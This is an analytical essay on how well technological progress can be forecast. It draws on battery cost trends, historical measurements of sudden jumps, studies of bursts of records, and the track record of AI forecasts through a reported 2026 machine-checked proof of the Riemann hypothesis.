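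In December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast that average battery pack prices would fall further in 2026, to $105 per kWh (Bloomberg, *Why global battery prices are expected to drop again in 2026*, 2025). Instead the average rose to $117, an increase of 5 per cent after inflation and only the second rise since 2010. *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (Joule Post, 2026) attributes the rise to strong demand for grid storage batteries, more expensive materials, Chinese tax changes and American tariffs. Prices for electric car packs rose by only 2 per cent. Evelina Stoikou of BloombergNEF said such pressures typically aren't enough to change the trend over five or ten years (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, 2026).

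Lithium-ion battery packs still cost 92 per cent less than in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), an average fall of about 15 per cent a year. Most of that fall came before 2020. iDNES.cz's *Baterie ve světě zdražily o pět procent*, a Czech report on the survey, puts the 2026 price about a third below the 2020 price. That implies a 2020 price of roughly $175 per kilowatt-hour in today's money, so prices fell by about 19 per cent a year before 2020 but have fallen by only 6 or 7 per cent a year since.

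Someone in 2020 who extended the previous decade's trend in battery prices would have forecast about $48 for 2026, less than half the actual price. That forecast would have been too optimistic, whereas solar forecasters who relied on the trend were too pessimistic. In both cases the rate of progress changed, and nothing in the earlier prices showed whether it would speed up or slow down.

### What the cost data leave out

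Farmer and Lafond's sample favors technologies that became cheaper. They collected whatever data were available, then dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. They judged this from the complete records, including years that earlier forecasters could not have seen, so someone forecasting in 1970 would not have known to leave out nuclear power.

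The collection is also an unusual sample of technologies. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were chemicals and metals such as PVC, ammonia and aluminium. Longer records allow more forecasts, so American milk, with 79 years of prices, supplied about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. The results changed little when Farmer and Lafond gave each technology equal weight or removed half of them at random. But neither check tests how well the method would work on technologies missing from the collection.

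Cost curves can't be drawn for technologies that never became products. Fusion power plants have no price record because nobody has sold one, and solar price records begin in 1956, so nobody in 1940 could have used them to predict a practical solar cell. Even young products have too little data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) proposes a partial solution. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a design was and how much it had to vary from site to site, which experts can judge fairly reliably. They then used the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected costs largely overlapped with the actual ones, though all three were already working products.

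A forecaster also needs a unit that means the same thing over time. A watt of solar capacity is the same in 2026 as it was in 1980, but televisions have changed, and the abilities of AI systems are even harder to measure on a single scale.

A smooth cost curve can also hide a sudden advance. Suppose an inventor finds a way to halve the cost of making a product, and a tenth of the factories adopt it each year. The average cost will fall steadily for ten years, by an average of about 7 per cent a year.

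Farmer and Lafond looked for heavy tails, meaning yearly changes so large that a bell curve would almost never produce them, and found little evidence of them. This supports gradual progress. But in their simulations heavy tails mainly increased the errors of short forecasts, and the real errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than the model predicted, though still within the range expected from chance. Farmer and Lafond could therefore have missed occasional jumps.

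*From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost of launching cargo into space follows Wright's law almost perfectly, but that progress has probably sped up since 2010. It projects that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040 if the amount launched keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. A similar projection made in 2009 would have missed this acceleration.

*The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends such as Moore's law as the sum of many S-shaped curves. Each curve belongs to one innovation, which improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all as it reaches its limits. The total keeps rising only if a new innovation takes over in time. Someone who extends the trend therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding new innovations, but doesn't need to know what they will be.

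## Measurements of sudden jumps in technology

Cost curves are a poor way to find sudden advances, because they average over many factories and cover only products that people already buy. AI Impacts looked for jumps directly in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the heights of the tallest structures of the past several thousand years to the ratings of chess programs.

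The researchers measured a jump by calculating how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, then subtracting the years it actually took. One example is the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, meaning it carries electricity without resistance. The record rose from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or about 0.41 K a year. In 1987 it reached 93 K. The extra 58 K would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so the jump was about 140 years.

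Because of the subtraction, catching up after a stall doesn't count as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, the measured jump is zero (AI Impacts, 2019), though people working in the field would probably still call it sudden.

The size of a jump also depends on how one draws the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Assuming ship sizes had been growing at a constant rate, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have become vertical in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The researchers therefore also judged by eye whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from any plausible continuation of the trend.

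*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 technological jumps equivalent to at least ten years of progress at previous rates, but only 20 were robust. It describes each of the ten events that produced robust jumps of more than a century.

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
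| Great Eastern | 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
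| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at its previous rate. These jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend because each one was so large. If a trend has one 100-year jump every thousand years, it makes 1,100 years' worth of progress in that time, and the jump accounts for 9 per cent of it. A larger jump would account for more. Twenty-six of the 38 trends had no such jump, and in the other 12, the jumps accounted for 38 per cent of the progress.

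### How common jumps are

These rates are probably too high for technology in general. The researchers wanted to find jumps, so they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online images for graphs with abrupt changes. They call their result a loose upper bound. It is loose partly because they followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period. Grace admits that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if more work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

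The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a list of histories on Wikipedia, whose editors had no particular interest in jumps. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the sample. But he relied mainly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

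Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would leave 4 technologies in 50, or 8 per cent, compared with 12 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, or 32 per cent. One would expect AI Impacts to have the higher share if it had selected for jumps, but the difference depends almost entirely on Sempere's guess. Sempere also counted technologies rather than trends, and a broad technology such as robotics includes many trends, any of which might have jumped.

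### Three large jumps

Nuclear weapons made the largest jump. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the energy of explosives from about half to about twice that of the same weight of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace if that progress was exponential, and at more than 3,000 years on other assumptions. Physicists had found a new source of energy in nuclear reactions, which release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones.

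Nuclear weapons show no sudden jump if one measures the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes both the rest of a conventional bomb and the cost of delivery. Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a nuclear attack needed one aircraft and crew, while an equivalent conventional attack needed a great many. The full cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen suddenly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

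Grace considers two reasons why cost might change more smoothly than energy per kilogram. The first is that people carry out a project as soon as it is worth the money, so they seldom find one that is suddenly a great bargain. She rejects this for nuclear weapons, because a few years earlier even physicists generally thought them impossible, so nobody had priced one and decided to wait. The second is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. This second reason is plausible, but the single case of nuclear weapons is weak evidence for it.

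The jump in superconducting temperature is a better example of one that seemed to start a period of faster progress. According to a list from the National Academies, the record had stood at 23.2 K since 1973, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much above 30 K. In 1986 researchers reached 35 K with a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material. Others quickly tried similar ceramics, and one of them, YBCO, produced the jump to 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* calculates that the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year.

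A forecast based on the new rate would have been badly wrong. The record at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993, and a rise of 5.7 K a year would have brought it to about 321 K by 2026, well above room temperature. Instead it stayed at 133 K for more than thirty years, until a team at the University of Houston reached 151 K, according to Cold Facts' *Scientists break 30 year superconductivity record at normal pressure* (2026). The team prepared the material under high pressure, then released the pressure in a way that preserved the material's state. The result is fragile. Dumé's *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (2026) reports that the material remained stable for about three days when kept at 77 K.

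Whether the 2026 superconductivity record counts as a jump depends on which earlier rate of progress it is compared with. At 0.41 K a year, the increase of 18 K would have taken about 44 years. It took 33, so it was an 11-year jump. At 5.7 K a year, it would have taken about three years, so the field was 30 years behind. Whether progress had stalled before 2026 also depends on the measure. *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching* notes that researchers had reached 164 K and later more than 200 K, but only at enormous pressures. A chart that ignored pressure would show a good deal of progress in the years when the ordinary-pressure record did not move.

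The jump in transatlantic travel speed came when steady progress passed a threshold. For about eighty years before 1919, shipping lines gradually raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

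Aeroplanes became faster gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But the first aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved speed and range together for 16 years. The transatlantic record jumped when aeroplanes could finally fly far enough to make the crossing, because it then reflected all the speed they had gained in that time.

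Missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957, and the size of the jump was largely fixed in advance. A ballistic missile gets its speed at the start and then coasts, so it has to be fast to go far. Grace estimates that crossing the Atlantic takes at least about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft then flying, so the first missile with enough range had to break the record by an enormous margin. Nobody could have predicted this from a chart of Atlantic crossings alone, but Grace points out that someone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have.

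### Famous advances without a large jump

Some of the best-known breakthroughs show little or no jump in AI Impacts' measurements. Penicillin cured syphilis, but American deaths from the disease show no jump of even ten years' progress. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked about as well in patients who completed the treatment, though more patients probably completed treatment with penicillin because it was much less unpleasant to take. The researchers looked only briefly at how well the two drugs worked, and they did not check penicillin's effect on other infections, which may have been greater.

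Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, increased the amount one worker could clean in a day by the equivalent of 10 to 25 years of earlier progress. The historical figures are so poor that the researchers did not count this jump as robust. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to have made much larger jumps, though missing records might explain the size of those jumps. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin and kept growing at about the same rate afterwards, and people used other cleaning methods for at least another sixty years.

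AlexNet, a neural network that won an annual image-recognition contest in 2012, mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images. No other entry in the contest's first three years got below 25 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. Yet AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, partly because the contest had just two earlier years of results, and partly because a jump measured in years is hard to achieve in a fast-moving field. If the error rate had been about 26 per cent and falling by 2.5 points a year, a ten-year jump would have required an error rate below zero. In a slow-moving field, the same improvement could have counted as a jump of decades.

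A breakthrough can be important without being a jump. Penicillin made an existing kind of treatment tolerable, and AlexNet persuaded researchers to adopt a different method. Conversely, some of the ten largest jumps had little practical value. The Great Eastern lost money for years, until a new owner used it to lay the second telegraph cable. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. Its shells carried a small payload, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Engineers might have been able to build such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

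Jumps may still be useful as a warning of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record speed of aircraft rose by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 broke the record with a jump equal to 19 years of progress at that rate. Afterwards the record rose by 129 miles an hour each year.

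Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured jumps. Suppose a record rises by one unit a year for a long time and then by 20 units a year. The first year at the new rate brings 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate, so it counts as a 19-year jump. A large enough increase in the rate will always produce a "jump", even if progress then continues steadily at the new rate. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that someone should check.

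Faster progress does not always last. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height record from 62.5 to 146.5 metres within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

### Long stalls and bursts of records

AI Impacts looked for unusually large advances. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) instead studied every new record, however small. They collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields. The data included 33 families of superconductors, protein structures, AI tests, programming and data-science contests, Formula 1 lap speeds, and laboratory experiments in which volunteers took turns improving a wheel. For each task, they recorded which attempts advanced the frontier, the best performance so far.

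In all nine fields, most attempts fell within a few long stalls, and the records came in bursts. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took. The number of records also varied far more between tasks than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success.

Yin and Wang compared these results with two simple theories. If every attempt were a fresh draw from the same lottery, the hundredth attempt would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance, so records would quickly become rare. If instead people always built on the best solution with a constant chance of improving it, records would keep arriving at the same rate. The actual numbers fell between the two predictions.

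Their own model combines both kinds of attempt. In a radical attempt, an inventor replaces every part of a solution at random. In an incremental one, the inventor takes the best existing solution and tries to improve one part. When that works, inventors turn to another part, which may be easier to improve. One success therefore makes another more likely, until inventors reach a part that is already hard to improve.

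Suppose inventors have made n attempts, of which the last Q have failed to set a record. The model says that the chance of no record in the next w attempts is about:

n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

The first fraction is for radical attempts. If n + w attempts are drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best is among the first n is n/(n + w). The second fraction applies the same reasoning to incremental attempts on the current part, which began after the last record. The share of radical attempts does not appear in the formula because it changes the number of past and future attempts in the same proportion.

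After 100 attempts, the chance that the next 20 will bring no radical record is 100/120, or 83 per cent. If the last record came 20 attempts ago, the chance of no incremental record is 20/40, or 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 42 per cent chance of no record of either kind, so the chance of at least one is about 58 per cent. If the last record came 80 attempts ago, the chance of no incremental record rises to 80/100, the chance of no record of either kind rises to 67 per cent, and the chance of at least one falls to about 33 per cent. With radical attempts alone, the chance of a record would be 17 per cent in either case.

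The formula also allows for very long waits, because its distribution of waiting times has a heavy tail. With 80 failures since the last record, there is an even chance of a new one within about 37 attempts, but still a 3 per cent chance of none in the next 400. If every attempt had the same chance of success, with the same even chance of a record within 37 attempts, the probability of waiting more than 400 would be only about 0.05 per cent.

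Yin and Wang tested the idea behind the model with a series of programming contests. In the early contests everyone could see the best solution so far, but in later ones the organisers hid all solutions for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records over the same length of time when they could see the solutions. This supports the claim that many records come from people improving the current best.

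Another possible explanation for why long waits follow long stalls is that some tasks are harder than others. A hard task will tend to have gone a long time without a record and to wait a long time for the next one, even if its chance of a record never changes. The difference may not matter much to a forecaster, since a long stall is a reason to expect a longer wait under either explanation. It matters more to someone who hopes to end the stall by changing how people work.

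Two other features of the study limit its use in forecasting dates. Yin and Wang counted each record equally, so a burst of records may add up to very little improvement. They also counted attempts rather than years, so the calculation above covers the next year if inventors make 20 attempts a year, but the next decade if they make two.

When effort keeps growing, records can arrive at a steady rate even though each typically takes more attempts than the last. Suppose the total number of attempts doubles every year. For radical attempts, the chance of a record each year is one half, because the best attempt so far is equally likely to be in the old half or the new half. The typical wait grows from thousands of attempts to millions but stays about the same number of years. If effort stops growing, the waits get longer in years too.

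### Steps in electronic components

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) did use calendar years. It followed up a finding by Sood and Tellis (2005), who studied 14 technologies in four markets and saw performance rise in steps, with little improvement in between, instead of along one S-shaped curve. M'Hamdi and Jeong had much more data, covering about 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser.

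The researchers studied 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they found the value that only the best 1 per cent of products exceeded, and they defined the frontier as the highest such value so far. Where a lower number is better, as with leakage current, they reversed the scale. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26 per cent between observations as a substantial advance, and treated advances in consecutive years as one episode.

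Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72 and 83 per cent when the 26 per cent threshold was replaced with others from about 12 to 100 per cent. M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that in three-year periods that began with an advance, that first advance supplied an average of 79.3 per cent of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. A capability that doubled in one year and then improved by 9 per cent in each of the next two would give about the same figure.

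Much of this pattern, in which 77.8 per cent of episodes lasted one year, would appear by chance, so it is weaker evidence for sudden progress than it sounds. In the larger sample that M'Hamdi and Jeong used for forecasting, each case was one capability in one year, and advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 cases, or 11 per cent. If each year had an independent 11 per cent chance of an advance, 89 per cent of episodes would last one year, since an episode continues only if the next year also has an advance. The 29 selected capabilities may have advanced more often than that, but the 77.8 per cent share still shows mainly that large advances were uncommon, not that something confined them to single years.

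The method is also biased towards finding sudden jumps. A frontier defined as the best value so far can never fall, so a lucky year raises it and an ordinary year leaves it flat. Annual data can't distinguish a change that happened in one week from one that took twelve months. Some years had too few products to measure, so progress over several years could appear as a single advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge all of this. They also selected the 29 capabilities by hand and have not confirmed that the catalogue years are the years the products first went on sale.

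Their forecasting test used 204 capabilities, which they screened by fixed rules and then reviewed. They trained one model on four facts about a capability's past, such as how recently it had advanced. They trained another on those four facts and 20 more about the market, including the number of competing manufacturers and the movement of typical products. They trained each model only on data from earlier years and used it to predict which capabilities would advance the following year.

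The market data made the predictions worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen case with an advance above one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the data lowered this score in 15 of 19 years, by an average of 0.042. In 2009 it fell from 0.539 to 0.283, but that year had only four advances to predict. Leaving out 2009 and the other very bad year, 2016, reduces the average loss to 0.024. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave a 20 to 30 per cent chance of an advance, one followed only 10.7 per cent of the time.

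The test shows only that these particular market facts did not help these particular models, not that markets have no influence on technology. The catalogues contain no prices or sales, and the earliest models had as few as 55 cases from which to estimate the effects of 24 facts. With so few cases, a model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns.

The simpler model was not much use either. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.098, where lower is better. Giving every capability an 11 per cent chance of a jump each year would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975, although nobody could have known in advance that 11 per cent was the right figure. A component's past performance therefore gave almost no help in estimating the probability that it would jump in a given year.

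M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked for the clustering that Yin and Wang had found. A recent advance seemed at first to make another slightly more likely, but the effect was indistinguishable from chance once they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. They had only 109 complete intervals between advances, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The advances they studied were also much larger than most of Yin and Wang's records, and small improvements may cluster even if large ones don't.

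### Why the same technology can look smooth and jumpy

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, say that no one had reliably shown a jump in performance. They cite studies in which every field of technology improved exponentially over the long run, and argue that apparent jumps in fast-moving fields may come from missing data between measurements.

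This is a fair objection to many of AI Impacts' 88 jumps, especially the early cotton gins. It does not apply to nuclear weapons, because the researchers checked that no explosive of intermediate power came before them. Park and Magee looked for breakthroughs in knowledge by tracing which patents later inventors cited. One was a new kind of sensor for reading magnetic disks. They think such an invention can redirect a whole field while performance continues along the same curve.

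The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps in each trend that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in each of the others. A builder can push one feature to an extreme by giving up others, as the makers of the Paris Gun gave up accuracy. Cost is harder to improve in this way because it reflects every part of the design. The transatlantic speed records also fit this explanation. They rose in small steps while shipping companies competed to have the fastest liner, then in a few large steps later, when airlines cared less about the record. But the trends AI Impacts studied were not a random sample, and single features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find.

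Other jumps come from steady progress that reaches a threshold. A forecaster predicting when something will become possible should therefore identify the quantity that has to reach the threshold. For the Atlantic flight, that quantity was range, and the record for crossing speed gave no information about range.

Adding many small jumps together also produces a smooth curve. Suppose a product has 100 parts, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of an improvement that cuts the product's cost by a fixed small percentage. A chart of any one part will be flat in about nine years out of ten. The whole product will average ten improvements a year, with between 7 and 13 in about three-quarters of years. Its cost will fall fairly steadily, even though each improvement is sudden and nobody can predict which part will improve next.

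Farmer and Lafond's cost curves are averages, while M'Hamdi and Jeong looked at single capabilities of the best components. In a typical capability, only about 1.5 per cent of products came within 25 per cent of the frontier, so someone who followed the average component would miss most of the jumps. An industry can therefore have smooth average cost curves even when its best components improve in jumps.

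The averaging works only if the improvements are small and fairly independent. If all 100 parts depend on the same material, a better material will improve them all at once, and the total will jump. A single improvement can also be larger than all the others combined. Even if chemists had improved every ingredient of conventional bombs, explosive energy per kilogram would still have jumped in 1945 with the first nuclear weapons.

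## Forecasts of artificial intelligence and their results

AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s. Pessimists often cite the early dates, which passed decades ago. Over the past ten years, forecasters have also given dates and probabilities for narrower achievements, such as a gold medal in a mathematics contest, and many of these have now happened. The early forecasts were mostly too optimistic, but the recent ones were mostly too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do. Recent forecasts about its use in the wider world have a more mixed record.

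### Early promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosive growth of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in about 1994, 16 years later than the date he gave in 1962.

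Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources and found that some of the most famous were more qualified or less well sourced than they seem. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of job. The most extreme quotation, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, which attributed it to another founder, Marvin Minsky. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was carelessly written (it called Alan Turing "Ronald"). But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also too optimistic.

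The earliest known survey of experts dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The most pessimistic group was the largest and proved right, but about 59 per cent of respondents had expected such computers by 2022.

Muehlhauser tested the common argument that people have always over-hyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders. The history therefore contains only one period in which prominent researchers promised human-level AI far too soon,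 which is weak evidence of a permanent bias.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. In both groups, the most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Someone who repeats that prediction every year will eventually be right if the technology arrives, but provides no information about the date. The paper also tested a joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

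Their sample was narrower than it looks. Muehlhauser estimated that about 70 per cent of a closely related collection of forecasts came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts may partly reflect contact between the forecasters. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so each prediction of its arrival had either failed or could not yet be judged.

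### Surveys, a tournament and a bet

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The researchers thought AI would be able to write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, work in a shop by 2031 and write a bestselling book by 2049. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay when OpenAI released it in November 2022, about four years earlier than forecast. Most of the other dates have not passed.

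The survey was much less useful for dating human-level AI. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. But their median forecast for automating every occupation was about 120 years. The change of wording moved the answer by about 75 years, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

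In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people gave their forecasts as probabilities. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four concerned AI. Three asked about scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

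| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models helped with all four outcomes, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500. The results are closer to one large surprise than to four, but both groups were clearly surprised in the same direction.

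The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the specialists' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. A general tendency towards pessimism therefore can't explain the mistakes about AI. Carbon capture requires funding and building large plants, while developers can test a new language model as soon as they finish training it.

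Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so the tournament did not help in choosing whom to trust about the distant future.

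The Olympiad result also bears on a dispute about whether AI progresses smoothly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. His 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that he put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 below 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one on similar questions.

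That is a modest shift, and two other facts count in Christiano's favour. He gave only a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, and in 2025 the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems but not the last. Google DeepMind's system had also come within a point of gold in 2024, though it took far longer than the contest allows. People following the results therefore had a year's warning, as the staff of the National Ignition Facility did with fusion. Christiano was mainly wrong about the speed of progress, and the result is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth.

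The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and puts the same questions to a group of superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked both groups when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

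Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. On that condition, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians of 80 and 50 per cent gives an overall chance of about 40 per cent by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not only some way after 2050.

The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. Respondents may misread such a question, and their answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a similar complaint about another of the panel's questions. The organisers corrected their description of that question but said the problem did not affect their main findings.

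### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics and one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in a statement quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

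In November 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* was December 2059, from 21 forecasters (isinlor, 2020). The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus's forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached about 2035 just before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" in October.

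| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected year | Signed timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 2059 | −33 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s | −14 to −23 |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | "maybe 2050" | −24 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | about 2035 | −9 |

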